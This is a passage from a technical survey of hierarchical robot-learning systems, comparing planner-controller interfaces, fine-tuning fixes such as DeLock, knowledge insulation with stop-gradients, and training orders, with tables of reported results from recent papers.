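Yang and colleagues also corrupted the planner's messages. At the highest error rate for the rectangles, success fell from 83.3% to 57.0%, while the same error rate for the sentences reduced it to 12.0%. The controller can often find the right object in the whole image when the rectangle is wrong, but it can learn which action to perform only from the sentence.

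Wrong rectangles still did harm, since 57.0% is well below the 70.6% of the version without a region. At a 60% error rate, HiVLA scored 70.8%, about the same as that version. The real planner was far more accurate than that, and its rectangles overlapped the correct ones by 90% on average.

### Pictures of the desired scene

A picture can specify an arrangement that would take many sentences to describe, such as the layout of several pieces of fruit on one plate. But it shows only the result, and a loose grip and a firm one look almost the same. The planner also needs an image generator, and the images it makes specify details that don't matter, such as exactly where the banana lies on the plate.

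Builders can reduce these problems by combining pictures with words. *π0.7* (2026) presents a controller whose training prompts contain a task description, more detailed language, generated subgoal images and information about the recording, including how well the task went. The detailed language can describe how to move, which a picture leaves out. The information about performance also lets the controller learn from failed attempts without imitating them.

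### Latent vectors

A latent vector can carry information that is hard to put into words. The humanoid robot model Helix uses one to link a slow VLM to a fast controller. *TaskFrame* (Wang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of link in Minecraft.

TaskFrame's planner runs once per task. It writes a list of steps and ends each one with a special marker. The planner's internal numbers at that marker form a vector, which depends on the step, the image and the earlier steps. The program stores these vectors and passes the one for the current step to the controller, which outputs key presses, mouse clicks and camera movements at every timestep of the game.

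People can read the list of steps, but the controller receives only vectors. If the vector for "kill the cow" steers the controller towards a sheep, the log still shows the correct step. Replacing the planner is also harder than it would be if the controller received sentences, because the controller would need new training to use another VLM's vectors.

Wang and colleagues compared several arrangements on 50 recordings of human play that neither network was trained on. At each moment, the agent received the recorded history and predicted the player's next action. The scores for keys and buttons run from 0 to 1, and both missed presses and wrongly predicted ones lower them.

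| Arrangement | Keys | Mouse buttons | Camera error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controller alone, without a goal | 0.16 | 0.32 | 6.8° |
| Planner alone | 0.21 | 0.38 | 6.6° |
| Planner's goals as text | 0.24 | 0.45 | 5.9° |
| Planner's goals as vectors | 0.27 | 0.49 | 5.6° |
| Annotated correct goals | 0.29 | 0.52 | 5.4° |

The planner alone has to predict about a second of actions from a single observation, so it cannot react to anything that happens during that second. The controller alone can react but has no information about what the player is trying to do. Replacing the planner's goals with correct ones improved results only slightly, so most of the remaining error comes from the controller.

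The experiment doesn't show that vectors are a better interface than words, because only the vector version used a planner and controller that had trained together. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions to this joint training. In the text version, a general VLM first converts each sentence into a vector, and the controller had never trained with this planner's output.

Other tests changed only the goal while the agent played. The agent held a sword, stood in front of four animals or zombies, and had to kill one.

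| Goal | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Normal goal from the planner | 51% |
| Normal instruction, but no image for the planner | 31% |
| Empty goal | 25% |
| Goal from a different task, such as mining | 13% |

With an empty goal, the controller still killed a target in a quarter of the attempts. It could do this because everything in front of it was a valid target. The mismatched goal halved that rate, so the controller evidently responds to its goal and does worse with a wrong goal than with none.

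Performance fell by 20 points when the planner had no image, even though the instruction was correct, so the vector seems to carry useful information about the scene as well as the step. But the planner always had an image during training, so part of the drop may come from unusual vectors it produces without one.

### Labelling past behaviour with instructions

A controller has to learn what its messages mean, but most recordings of behaviour don't include messages. Builders can add them afterwards by labelling each stretch of behaviour with an instruction it satisfies. For example, if a robot was meant to put the lime on the green plate but put it on the yellow one, the recording is still a correct demonstration of "put the lime on the yellow plate".

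*Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (Tang, Allen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in Instruct-to-Act, a game-playing system that needs no human demonstrations. The controller contains a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and practises partly on those predictions.

1. The controller plays without instructions, and the program stores its observations and actions.
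2. The program picks random stretches of 1 to 20 steps until they cover half of the stored data.
3. GPT-4o receives frames from one stretch, the list of actions and some guidance about the game. It writes one short command that would have led a competent controller to act this way, such as "Mine stone blocks with a wooden pickaxe".
4. A small language model turns the command into a vector. The controller learns to produce the recorded actions when it receives this vector, and to signal at the last step that it has completed the command.

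The loss for step 4 is behaviour cloning with the instruction as an extra input:

$$L_{\text{BC}} = -\lambda \sum_{k} \sum_{t=u_k}^{v_k} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, e_k)$$

Here stretch $k$ runs from step $u_k$ to step $v_k$, $e_k$ is the vector for its command, $s_t$ is the controller's internal summary of the game so far, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this loss. Labelling can only attach words to things the controller already does, so the controller also learns from the game's reward throughout. This pushes it towards better behaviour and gives the VLM more useful stretches to label. The method added about 17% to the computing time on graphics processors.

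With GPT-4o as the planner, the combined agent beat both of its parts in all seven games. Each game is scored differently, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Game | Controller alone | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atari | 809 | 670 | 891 |
| Minecraft, finding a diamond | 8.2 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Crafter | 12.6 | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| DMLab | 67 | 56 | 76 |
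| Overcooked | 170.2 | 180.4 | 193.2 |
| Pico Park | 30.7 | 50.3 | 70.1 |
| MindCraft | 40.0 | 50.2 | 70.2 |

The gains were largest in Pico Park and MindCraft, where several agents must cooperate and their planners can divide the work by messaging each other. JARVIS-1, a system designed for Minecraft, still beat Instruct-to-Act at finding a diamond, scoring 12.3.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the content of the labels mattered by training Minecraft controllers on different kinds of labels and using the same planner, a Qwen model, for all of them. Controllers trained on labels from the VLM scored 11.1, and those trained on sentences from fixed templates scored 9.9. Random strings gave 8.3, almost the same as the 8.2 without instructions. Labels taken from the game's internal data did best, at 11.4, but many environments don't supply such data.

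People also checked whether the controller followed instructions. In each of three games and with each of three planners, it followed between 86% and 97% of 200 new instructions. Most failures involved vague commands such as "try something different". Controllers trained on one VLM's labels worked about equally well with planners from other VLMs, so they were not tied to one model's phrasing. However, each game needed its own controller. In an early experiment, a single controller for all the games scored about 10% lower in Minecraft.

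### Why fine-tuning reduces steerability

A controller fine-tuned on a narrow set of demonstrations can lose its ability to follow varied commands, as π0.5 did when Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it on a single instruction.

The loss explains much of this. If every demonstration has the instruction "put the banana on the yellow plate", the instruction cannot help predict the action, so a network that ignores it reaches the same loss as one that uses it. The demonstrations also contain no other wording for the same task, so training does nothing to preserve the right response to "place the banana on the yellow dish", and the weight changes that improve the movement may disturb that response.

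In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related failure, in which the instruction asks for a different object or place from the one in the demonstrations. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations per task. In one task, the model learned to stack a blue block on a green one. When the instruction reversed the colours, a model with ordinary fine-tuning still stacked blue on green. Its attention, a measure of which parts of the image influence the processing of the words, stayed on the blue block.

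They trace this failure partly to the image-processing part of the network. A common way to fine-tune a VLA keeps most of the language and action weights fixed and trains small additions to them, but lets the image-processing weights change freely. If those weights change too much, the later parts of the network can no longer match words to objects.

### Restoring steerability

Huang and colleagues' repair, DeLock, has one part for training and one for use. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty to the loss:

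$$L = L_{\text{BC}} + \lambda \lVert \theta_v - \theta_v^{\text{pre}} \rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_v$ stands for the current image-processing weights and $\theta_v^{\text{pre}}$ for their values before fine-tuning. The further the weights move, the larger the penalty.

The other part works while the robot is running. At each of the shifts by which π0.5 turns random numbers into an action chunk, DeLock computes two directions, $v_{\text{old}}$ for the instruction from fine-tuning and $v_{\text{new}}$ for the new instruction. It then exaggerates the difference:

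$$v = v_{\text{old}} + w\,(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose the robot has learned to take the right cup and now receives the command "put left cup to box". In this example, the numbers are invented and positive values move the arm right. The old instruction gives 1.0 and the new one gives 0.6, so the new words have some effect, but the arm would still go right. With $w = 4$, the result is $1.0 + 4 \times (0.6 - 1.0) = -0.6$, and the arm goes left.

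The table shows the total number of successful trials for instructions that were not in the fine-tuning data. RETAIN is an earlier method that blends the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

| Version | Different object | Different position | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeLock | 55 of 60 | 38 of 60 | 13 of 20 |
| Without the exaggerated difference | 50 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| Without the weight penalty | 18 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
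| Image-processing weights completely fixed | 43 of 60 | 21 of 60 | 4 of 20 |
| RETAIN | 9 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 1 of 20 |

The penalty alone was nearly enough for new objects. New positions needed both parts, because the habit of reaching towards one side persisted even when the network could still match words to the image. Freezing the weights completely worked less well than the penalty, probably because the image-processing part of the network needs to adapt a little to the new task.

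More data doesn't always solve the problem. A version of π0.5 fine-tuned on a much larger robot dataset took the left cup in only 11 of 20 trials, which is about chance. It never opened the correct door when pictures of fruit marked the doors.

DeLock is awkward to use under a planner because the builder must specify the old instruction as a contrast, and there is no obvious one to choose when the controller was fine-tuned on many instructions. Huang and colleagues tested changed targets, so their results don't show whether DeLock helps with reworded commands.

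### Training on several kinds of command

Builders can also prevent some of these problems by training the controller on more varied commands from the start. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, did this without collecting new robot recordings. They began with an existing dataset that had 38,000 task labels. Image models located the objects and the gripper in each recording, and Gemini divided the recordings into 206,000 subtasks and described them in different ways. The result was almost 2 million commands in six styles. For the banana, they would look like this:

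- **Task:** "put the banana on the yellow plate"
- **Subtask:** "reach for the banana"
- **Motion:** "move left and close the gripper"
- **Gripper path:** "move from [210, 340] to [415, 290]", where the numbers are positions in the image
- **Point:** "grasp the object at [210, 340]"
- **Combination:** "move left to the banana at [210, 340]"

All six are text, so an ordinary VLM can write them and people can read them. At each frame in training, the program picks one of the matching commands at random. The controller therefore receives many different commands for the same movement, a variety that a small fine-tuning dataset lacks.

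Chen and colleagues first let a person act as the planner, with at least two seconds between commands. With all six command styles available, the robot succeeded in nearly every trial. Points and gripper paths worked best for unfamiliar objects, because the controller could grasp them without recognizing their names. Motions were best for instructions about spatial relations, and task and subtask commands were reliable for familiar objects.

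With Gemini 3.0 as the planner, the robot made more progress on multi-step tasks when the planner could use every style than when it could send only subtasks. In one trial, the controller kept confusing a hammer with a mushroom. A planner limited to subtasks could recognise the mistake but could only repeat "reach for the hammer". With the other styles available, the planner sent "move right and up to the hammer handle".

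The planner had no special training for this. It received short descriptions of the styles, along with the earlier images and commands, and switched style when a command didn't work. This suits a builder who can retrain the controller but not the planner. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the controller stays this responsive after later fine-tuning on a small dataset, so a builder who adapts it to a new task should retest its response to all six styles.

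## Training the networks separately, in sequence or together

After choosing an interface, a builder has to train the networks on both sides of it. Training usually starts with recordings, before any learning by trial and error. The builder also has to decide whether to let the controller's gradient pass back into the network that supplies its input.

Much of the evidence comes from single VLAs, because many of them also consist of two networks. A VLM processes the images and the instruction, which covers perception and, in some models, planning. A smaller network, the action expert, is the controller and uses the VLM's internal activations to produce the action chunk. In π0, the language part of the VLM has 2 billion weights and the action expert has 300 million.

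### Four training arrangements

| Arrangement | Which weights change | What it protects | What it risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze one network | Only those of the other network | Everything the frozen network has learned | The frozen network's output may lack details the other one needs |
| Train in stages | First one network's, then the other's or both | The second network, which starts with a trained partner | The first network learns without any feedback from the second |
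| Train end to end | All, from one loss | The fit between the networks | The VLM's earlier knowledge |
| Train together with some gradients blocked | All, but one network's errors can't change the other | The VLM's knowledge, from the new network's early errors | The VLM gets no direct correction from the movements |

Whether to train the networks separately, in sequence or together matters most when they exchange latent vectors or other internal numbers. Networks that exchange sentences can be trained separately, as Hi Robot's planner and controller were, because the labels on the recordings already define what each sentence means.

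Freezing also saves memory. *Per-Group Error, Not Total MSE* (2026) trained only the action expert of π0.5, because training the whole model would have needed more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. *Freeze, Share, Shrink* (2025) froze the action network instead, after training it on movements alone, and then trained a new part to feed it the observations. On the tasks tested, an action network with 5 million weights did at least as well as one with 244 million. These were small policies without a VLM, so the result may not hold for VLAs.

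π0.5 is an example of training in stages. Its VLM first learned to predict actions as text-like codes, and a new action expert joined it later, as Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe.

### End-to-end training in Helix

Helix, the humanoid robot model that links a slow VLM planner to a fast controller, is trained end to end. According to *Helix*, Figure's own account of the model, the planner has 7 billion weights and the controller has 80 million. The planner turns the image, the robot's state and the instruction into one latent vector. The controller receives this vector and its own camera images, and outputs an action. A single loss measures how far that action is from the recorded one.

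The gradient for the planner's weights $\theta_P$ has to pass back through the vector:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_P} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta_P}$$

The first factor is how the action affects the loss, the second is how the vector affects the action, and the third is how the planner's weights affect the vector. Suppose the hand closes two centimetres to the left of the banana, and a slightly different vector would have moved the hand to the right. The training program then shifts the planner's weights towards producing that vector.

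Figure trained both networks in a single stage on about 500 hours of recordings in which people steered the robots. After the recording, a VLM labelled short clips with instructions, as in Instruct-to-Act. Training simulated the delay between the two networks on the real robot. The controller outputs movements and an estimate of how much of the task is complete, which can serve as a termination rule.

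Figure reports that its humanoid robots running Helix picked up thousands of unfamiliar household objects, which shows that end-to-end training can work on a humanoid. It is unclear how much the end-to-end training helped, because Figure gives no success rate and no comparison with a frozen or separately trained planner.

### A separately trained balance network in Helix 02

Helix controlled only the robot's upper body. Its successor, which Figure announced in January 2026, also controls walking. *Introducing Helix 02*, again the company's own account, describes a third network below the other two. The controller now outputs target positions for all the robot's joints, and the new network turns these into motor commands that keep the robot upright.

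The balance network, which replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, has only 10 million weights and runs 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, using reinforcement learning to teach it to reproduce more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. The training used more than 200,000 simulated environments at once and varied their conditions so that the network would also work on a real robot.

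Separate training suits the balance network because the meaning of its inputs is fixed in advance. A target knee angle, for example, means the same thing whether the robot is carrying a bowl or closing a drawer, so the network needs neither images nor instructions. It can also be trained in simulation, where falls don't damage a real robot. The risk is that the controller may output target angles for a posture that wasn't covered in the balance network's training.

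In the main demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 separate actions without human help. As with the first Helix, Figure gives no success rate.

### How a new action expert damages a VLM

A new action expert starts with random weights, and the middle factor in the gradient formula for Helix depends on them. The first corrections therefore change the VLM even though they contain little useful information about how it should change. Driess and colleagues at Physical Intelligence blame such corrections for π0's trouble following instructions. In one test, they told the robot to put a spoon in a bin, and it picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

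*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem partly to the recordings. A 500-frame recording pairs 500 images with 500 actions but usually has only one instruction. A new action expert can therefore learn to ignore the instruction, as a narrowly fine-tuned controller can. If its gradients reach the VLM while it is learning this shortcut, they can also damage the VLM's processing of language.

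### Knowledge insulation

Driess and colleagues call their remedy knowledge insulation. The VLM and the action expert train at the same time on the same robot recordings, but the expert's errors can't change the VLM. The VLM learns about actions in another way, by predicting them as tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and produces. It also keeps training on ordinary images and text. The loss combines the two kinds of learning:

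$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_j M_j \log p(y_{j+1}\mid x_{1:j}) + \alpha\, M^{\text{act}}\, \lVert \omega - a - f(a_\tau)\rVert^2\Big]$$

$$a_\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\omega$$

The first term trains the VLM to predict the next token, $y_{j+1}$, from the earlier input, $x_{1:j}$. The mask $M_j$ is 1 where the VLM should make a prediction and 0 elsewhere.

The second term trains the action expert by flow matching. $a$ is the recorded action chunk, and $\omega$ is a set of random numbers of the same size. The expert receives $a_\tau$, a mixture of the two, where $\tau$ sets the share of the recorded action. Its output $f(a_\tau)$ should equal $\omega - a$, which determines how to shift the random numbers towards an action. The mask $M^{\text{act}}$ is 0 for examples without actions, such as captioned web photos.

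The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the second term counts. If the expert's gradients can reach the VLM, both terms change it, and when $\alpha$ is too large, gradients from the untrained expert dominate the VLM's updates. With knowledge insulation, the second term changes only the expert, so Driess and colleagues could set $\alpha$ to 1.

### The stop-gradient in the attention layer

The two networks are connected only through attention, which lets one part of a network gather information from other parts. At each layer, every token has a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. How closely one token's query matches another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the first receives.

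The action expert uses its own queries to read the VLM's keys and values. Knowledge insulation puts a stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}$, on both. With $b$ for the VLM and $a$ for the action expert, and without the mask that controls which tokens can read which, the expert's part of the layer is

$$(P_{ab},\, P_{aa}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(Q_a\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b)^\top,\; Q_a K_a^\top\big)$$

$$E_a = P_{ab}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa}V_a$$

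$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values. The softmax turns the query-key match scores into weights that add up to 1. $P_{ab}$ contains the weights the expert gives to the VLM's tokens, and $P_{aa}$ contains the weights it gives to its own. $E_a$ is the information the expert collects.

The expert receives the same keys and values from the VLM with or without the stop-gradient, but backpropagation treats them as constants. If the stop-gradient applied only to the values, the error could still change the VLM through the keys.

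### Why the VLM still needs action tokens

If the builder blocks the expert's gradients and does nothing else, the VLM learns nothing about movement. Questions about web photos may teach it to recognise a banana, but they rarely require it to judge how far the banana is from a gripper. The expert can't recover such details if the VLM's keys and values don't contain them. Driess and colleagues therefore consider blocking the gradients sensible only if the VLM also learns to predict actions.

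A method named FAST turns actions into tokens. It describes each joint's movement over a chunk of actions as a sum of smooth waves, rounds the strength of each wave, and merges common combinations of the rounded values into single tokens. The vision-language model (VLM) can then learn these tokens with the same next-token loss as text.

The tokens and the expert's continuous numbers describe the same recorded action, so the attention mask stops each from attending to the other. Otherwise the expert could copy the answer from the tokens during training. When the robot is working, the VLM produces no action tokens, and only the expert generates movements. This avoids the main drawback of VLAs that act by writing tokens, which is that they are slow. π0-FAST, for example, takes about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement.

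The kind of token matters too. Simple tokens that represent each number separately gave worse results than FAST, though still better than training without tokens. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) keeps the stop-gradient but replaces FAST with a sequence whose first token summarises the whole chunk. The VLM has to predict this summary directly from the image and instruction, so the features the expert uses must already contain it.

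### The original experiments

Driess and colleagues tested their method on several real robots, running each model ten times on each task. One task was to open a drawer in a setting the robot hadn't trained in, put objects inside and close it. Another was to clear 12 objects from a table, separating dishes from rubbish.

On the drawer task, the insulated model did best and followed instructions better than π0 and a version without the stop-gradient. The stop-gradient was less important on the table task, where the version without it also did well in one of the two set-ups. Training on web images and text also helped, and a model trained on this data could follow instructions well even without the stop-gradient.

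The method also sped up training, since π0 needed 7.5 times as many steps as the insulated model to perform similarly on the table task. Most of this gain probably comes from the action tokens. π0 trains without them, while π0-FAST, which uses them but has no separate action expert whose gradients could be blocked, learned as quickly as the insulated model. Training on both tokens and continuous actions takes about 20% more computation, but the faster learning more than makes up for it.

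Results on generalisation were mixed. Web data was particularly important when a mobile robot had to put unfamiliar objects into a drawer. In real-robot tests based on the DROID dataset, with unfamiliar scenes and objects, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and π0-FAST scored 0.45, each with a margin of 0.09, so the differences could be due to chance. On LIBERO, the insulated model reached 96.0% on the 90-task set but only 85.8% on the ten long tasks, where another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, reached 94.5%.

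Driess and colleagues also tried freezing the VLM, the simplest way to protect it. Performance fell to 0%, which they illustrate with the drawer task and shirt folding. They conclude that a VLM never trained on robot data doesn't represent enough of what a robot needs.

### When a frozen VLM works

Other researchers have built working VLAs around frozen VLMs. *VLA-Adapter* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared three VLAs with frozen VLMs on LIBERO's ten long tasks. Its own model succeeded in 86.4% of trials, SmolVLA, a small open model, in 77.0%, and OpenVLA-OFT in 0.0%. *CamAct* (2026) adds training on camera movements from ordinary videos. When only its action network could learn, it scored 75.55% on LIBERO, compared with 65.30% without the videos.

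Designs also differ in which VLM layers the action network reads. OpenVLA-OFT reads the last layer, which is specialised for meaning and loses some visual detail. *VLA-Adapter* found that the middle layers work better for movement, and that reading all layers generally works better than any single one. *M²-VLA* (2026) also combines features from several layers of a frozen VLM.

*VLA-Adapter* also adds trainable inputs, called query tokens, to the VLM. Training adjusts these tokens to extract useful information from the VLM, whose weights stay fixed. The tokens work best at the deepest layers, because they have collected the most information by then.

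Training the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that first processes the image, could also help, because the frozen language part may then receive details that the original encoder discarded. Such a model is only partly frozen, so its success wouldn't contradict the 0% result. *CamAct* worked without a trainable encoder, since only its action network could learn.

The choice of layers can't explain the 0% result by itself, because the action expert that Driess and colleagues used already reads every layer. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Folding a real shirt and opening a drawer in a new place need precise information about shape and position, while LIBERO tests a model in the simulated scenes it trained on. Xu and colleagues used a variant of LIBERO that moves the objects or changes the requested object. π0 never succeeded on this variant, although it scores between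 85% and 99% on the original tasks. A model can therefore do well on LIBERO even if it represents the scene poorly.

Freezing the VLM lowers performance even on LIBERO. *VLA-Adapter* reached 95.0% with a trainable VLM, almost nine points more than with a frozen one. *CamAct* reached 98.10% with a trainable VLM, more than 22 points above its result with a frozen one.

A VLM that has already trained on robot data is a better candidate for freezing. *Per-Group Error, Not Total MSE*, for example, froze the VLM inside π0.5, which had already learned from data from many robots.

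### Preparing the action expert first

Xu and colleagues reversed the order of π0.5 and trained the action expert first. They split the policy into two factors:

$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) \propto \pi^p(a \mid v)\,\mathcal{L}(\ell \mid v, a)$$

The first factor is the probability of an action given only the image $v$. The second measures how well the instruction $\ell$ fits that image and action. In the first stage, the expert reads visual features from a frozen VLM and learns the first factor without instructions, so it can't learn to ignore them. The second stage adds the instructions and new layers to process them, and trains the expert further.

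They tested four versions on simulated pick-and-place tasks, in which the layout and camera angle changed from trial to trial.

| Version | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New expert, gradients pass | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| New expert, gradients blocked | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Prepared expert, gradients blocked | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
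| Prepared expert, gradients pass | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

Preparing the expert helped in every category, but blocking the gradients of a new expert helped little and did much worse with new containers. With a prepared expert, letting the gradients pass gave the best result in three of the four categories. This fits the idea that an untrained expert causes the damage.

The versions with blocked gradients trained only on robot recordings and apparently without action tokens, so their VLM was effectively frozen. They therefore don't test knowledge insulation as Driess and colleagues designed it, but they show that a frozen VLM can support more varied tasks than LIBERO's if the expert reads several of the VLM's layers and has some training beforehand.

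### Later tests of the stop-gradient

Two other groups tested the stop-gradient together with action tokens and found that it hurt performance. X Square Robot, a robotics company, trained four versions of its VLA from the same VLM and compared them on five real-robot tasks (*Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*, 2026). The version with action tokens and no stop-gradient completed 57.0% of the task steps on average. Starting with a stop-gradient and removing it later gave 49.6%, training without action tokens gave 36.6%, and keeping the stop-gradient throughout gave 31.9%.

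After the early phase of training, the expert's gradients made up only about 5% of the changes to the VLM. Most of the rest came from the action tokens and the ordinary images and text. But without the expert's contribution to those changes, the expert learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss.

In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the tokens and the stop-gradient by training models with and without each. They also varied which network trained first. All the models kept learning from general images and text. In the table, driving scores are the average share of the route completed in simulation, and manipulation scores are the average share of each task completed by a simulated robot arm. "π0.5 rebuilt" is the paper's own version of that model, and MolmoAct2 is another open VLA.

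| Test | Tokens, gradients blocked | Tokens, gradients pass | No tokens, gradients blocked | No tokens, gradients pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving, both networks from the start | 60.0% | 70.3% | 42.5% | 60.1% |
| Driving, VLM first | 64.8% | 64.6% | 55.5% | 58.7% |
| Driving, action expert first | 59.7% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 60.4% |
| Manipulation, π0.5 rebuilt | 19.5% | 30.7% | 10.3% | 32.9% |
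| Manipulation, MolmoAct2 | 22.0% | 24.3% | 14.5% | 36.5% |

Models trained with neither action tokens nor the expert's gradients did worst in every row, which supports the warning from Driess and colleagues that a stop-gradient needs action tokens. With tokens, passing the expert's gradients to the VLM still helped when both networks trained from the start, but made no difference when the VLM had trained first. π0.5 also trained the VLM first, so a stop-gradient may reduce performance little when training is staged this way.

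Higher scores didn't always mean safer driving. With tokens and staged training, the cars covered about as much of the route or more when the gradients passed, but they caused more collisions. Hancock and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The two studies found opposite effects of the tokens when gradients pass. X Square Robot's model did much better with them, while both manipulation models in the table did better without them. This may be because the manipulation models used FAST, whereas X Square Robot used tokens it had trained to match the VLM's visual features. In a separate test on four tasks, replacing FAST with X Square Robot's tokens raised average progress from 29.3% to 48.1%.

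Neither study found that the stop-gradient did much to protect the VLM's other abilities. X Square Robot's four versions scored similarly on questions about images, with the stop-gradient version slightly ahead. When Hancock and colleagues trained both networks from the start with tokens, the driving models' written explanations passed an automatic check 64.7% of the time with the stop-gradient and 64.9% without it. Training on actions can weaken a VLM. X Square Robot's full model lost 15 points on a test of everyday image questions, although it gained almost 22 at locating objects from the robot's point of view.

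### Systems that adopt knowledge insulation

Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026) did find a benefit in *FineART*. They continued training π0.5 on 1,718 hours of recordings of two-armed robots, in which people labelled every step. They then varied the stop-gradient and whether the model learned to write its next subtask before acting. They tested each version 25 times on each of six real-robot tasks.

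| Version | Success with stop-gradient | Success without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learns to write subtasks | 28.0% | 24.7% |
| No subtasks | 26.0% | 17.3% |

The averages have a standard error of three to four points, so the first difference could easily be due to chance and the second is only moderately convincing. The action expert in π0.5 had already been trained, so these models didn't face the random early gradients that knowledge insulation was meant to block. The stop-gradient may have protected the VLM in another way, for example by limiting how much it adapted to the new recordings.

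Learning subtasks had a much clearer effect on following instructions. Without the stop-gradient, the model that had learned subtasks put a donut into the correct one of three bins in all 25 trials, while the other model succeeded in 32%. On a longer breakfast task, both models failed every trial when working alone. When a person supplied each subtask, the model that had learned subtasks succeeded in 76% of trials and the other in 16%. A controller therefore needs to be trained on short commands to benefit from a planner that sends them.

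In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine knowledge insulation with training in stages for a laboratory robot. Their VLM first learns to predict FAST tokens. They then attach an action expert and train both networks with the stop-gradient in place. They weight the expert's loss by 10 instead of 1, as *FineART* does.

On six simulated laboratory tasks, LabVLA succeeded in 71.1% of trials in familiar conditions and 70.0% in altered ones. π0 came second, with 63.3% and 63.2%. LabVLA had also trained on a large set of simulated laboratory recordings that π0 hadn't seen, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stop-gradient. Ren and colleagues report that letting the expert's gradients through made the VLM's features less reliable, but they give no figures comparing training with and without the stop-gradient.

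Other recent builders let gradients pass between the networks. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a VLA that trains its VLM and action expert together end to end. No arrangement has yet been shown to work best for every model, and results may depend on the data, the tokens and each network's initial state.

### Choosing a training order

1. **Check whether the networks need to share gradients.** If they exchange sentences or joint positions, train them separately.
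2. **Try a frozen VLM.** It is the cheapest option and gives a baseline. Let the action expert read several layers, and test it with moved objects and new instructions. If it does well enough, there is no need to train the VLM.
3. **Otherwise, train the VLM on action tokens, mixed with general images and text.** The tokens teach it about movement, and the other data helps it keep its knowledge of objects and language.
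4. **Prepare a new action expert.** Train it against the frozen VLM until its movements are reasonable, or add it with a stop-gradient. Don't use a stop-gradient for long without action tokens, because the VLM would then learn nothing about movement.
5. **Compare blocked and free gradients from the same starting point.** Train one copy of the model each way and test both on the intended tasks, including unfamiliar instructions. Keep the stop-gradient if free gradients make the robot follow instructions less reliably, and remove it if they improve the movements without this cost.

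## Fitting the planner and controller to each other through experience

A planner and a controller can each do well in separate tests and still fail together. Suppose the planner sends the controller pictures of the desired scene, which it learned to produce from recordings of a person steering the arm. Its picture for the banana may show the gripper coming in low from the side, as it did in the recordings. If the controller can only grasp from above, it can't reach that position. In other cases the arm could easily reach the position, but the controller moves badly because the planner's pictures look unlike the ones in its training data.

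To fully correct either fault, the planner and controller have to attempt tasks together and learn from the results. More recordings of people aren't enough, because they contain neither this planner's subgoals nor this controller's attempts to reach them.

### Feudal reinforcement learning

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) describes a hierarchy in which each manager sets tasks for a sub-manager, and only the lowest level moves the agent.

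- **Reward hiding:** a manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out the command, whether or not the command was a good one. If the planner wrongly orders the banana onto the green plate, the controller earns its reward by putting it there. It earns nothing for putting the banana on the yellow plate, even though that was the right place.
- **Information hiding:** each level works only with the detail it needs for its own choices. A sub-manager receives its manager's command but not the larger command that the manager is trying to satisfy.

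Because of reward hiding, the controller can become skilled before the agent has completed any task. The commands can start out meaningless to the controller, because each one gets its meaning from the behaviour that earns a reward while that command is in force.

Dayan and Hinton tested the scheme in a maze of 32 by 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and so on. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring region or a search for the goal inside the current one. It updated its estimate of a command's value only when the levels below had carried out the command, so a failed attempt to go south didn't change the estimate for going south.

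The hierarchy learned more slowly than a flat learner at first, because many of its moves did not achieve what the higher levels had ordered. Later it became much faster, since a manager could send the agent straight to search a distant region. It was also faster after the goal moved, because the lower levels had already learned to get around the maze. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either learner, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. They also point out that each sub-manager has to learn every command its manager might give, even useless ones.

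### Why old experience misleads the planner

Ignoring every attempt in which the controller did not reach the subgoal wastes a lot of data, which is hard to collect on a robot. Later methods store past attempts and train on them repeatedly. Each entry stored for the planner contains the starting state, the subgoal, the reward and the state in which the controller stopped.

The last two items depend on how good the controller was at the time. If an early controller dropped the banana whenever it received "put the banana on the yellow plate", the stored entries make this subgoal look worthless. Even if the controller has since learned to place the banana reliably, the old entries still steer the planner away from a good subgoal.

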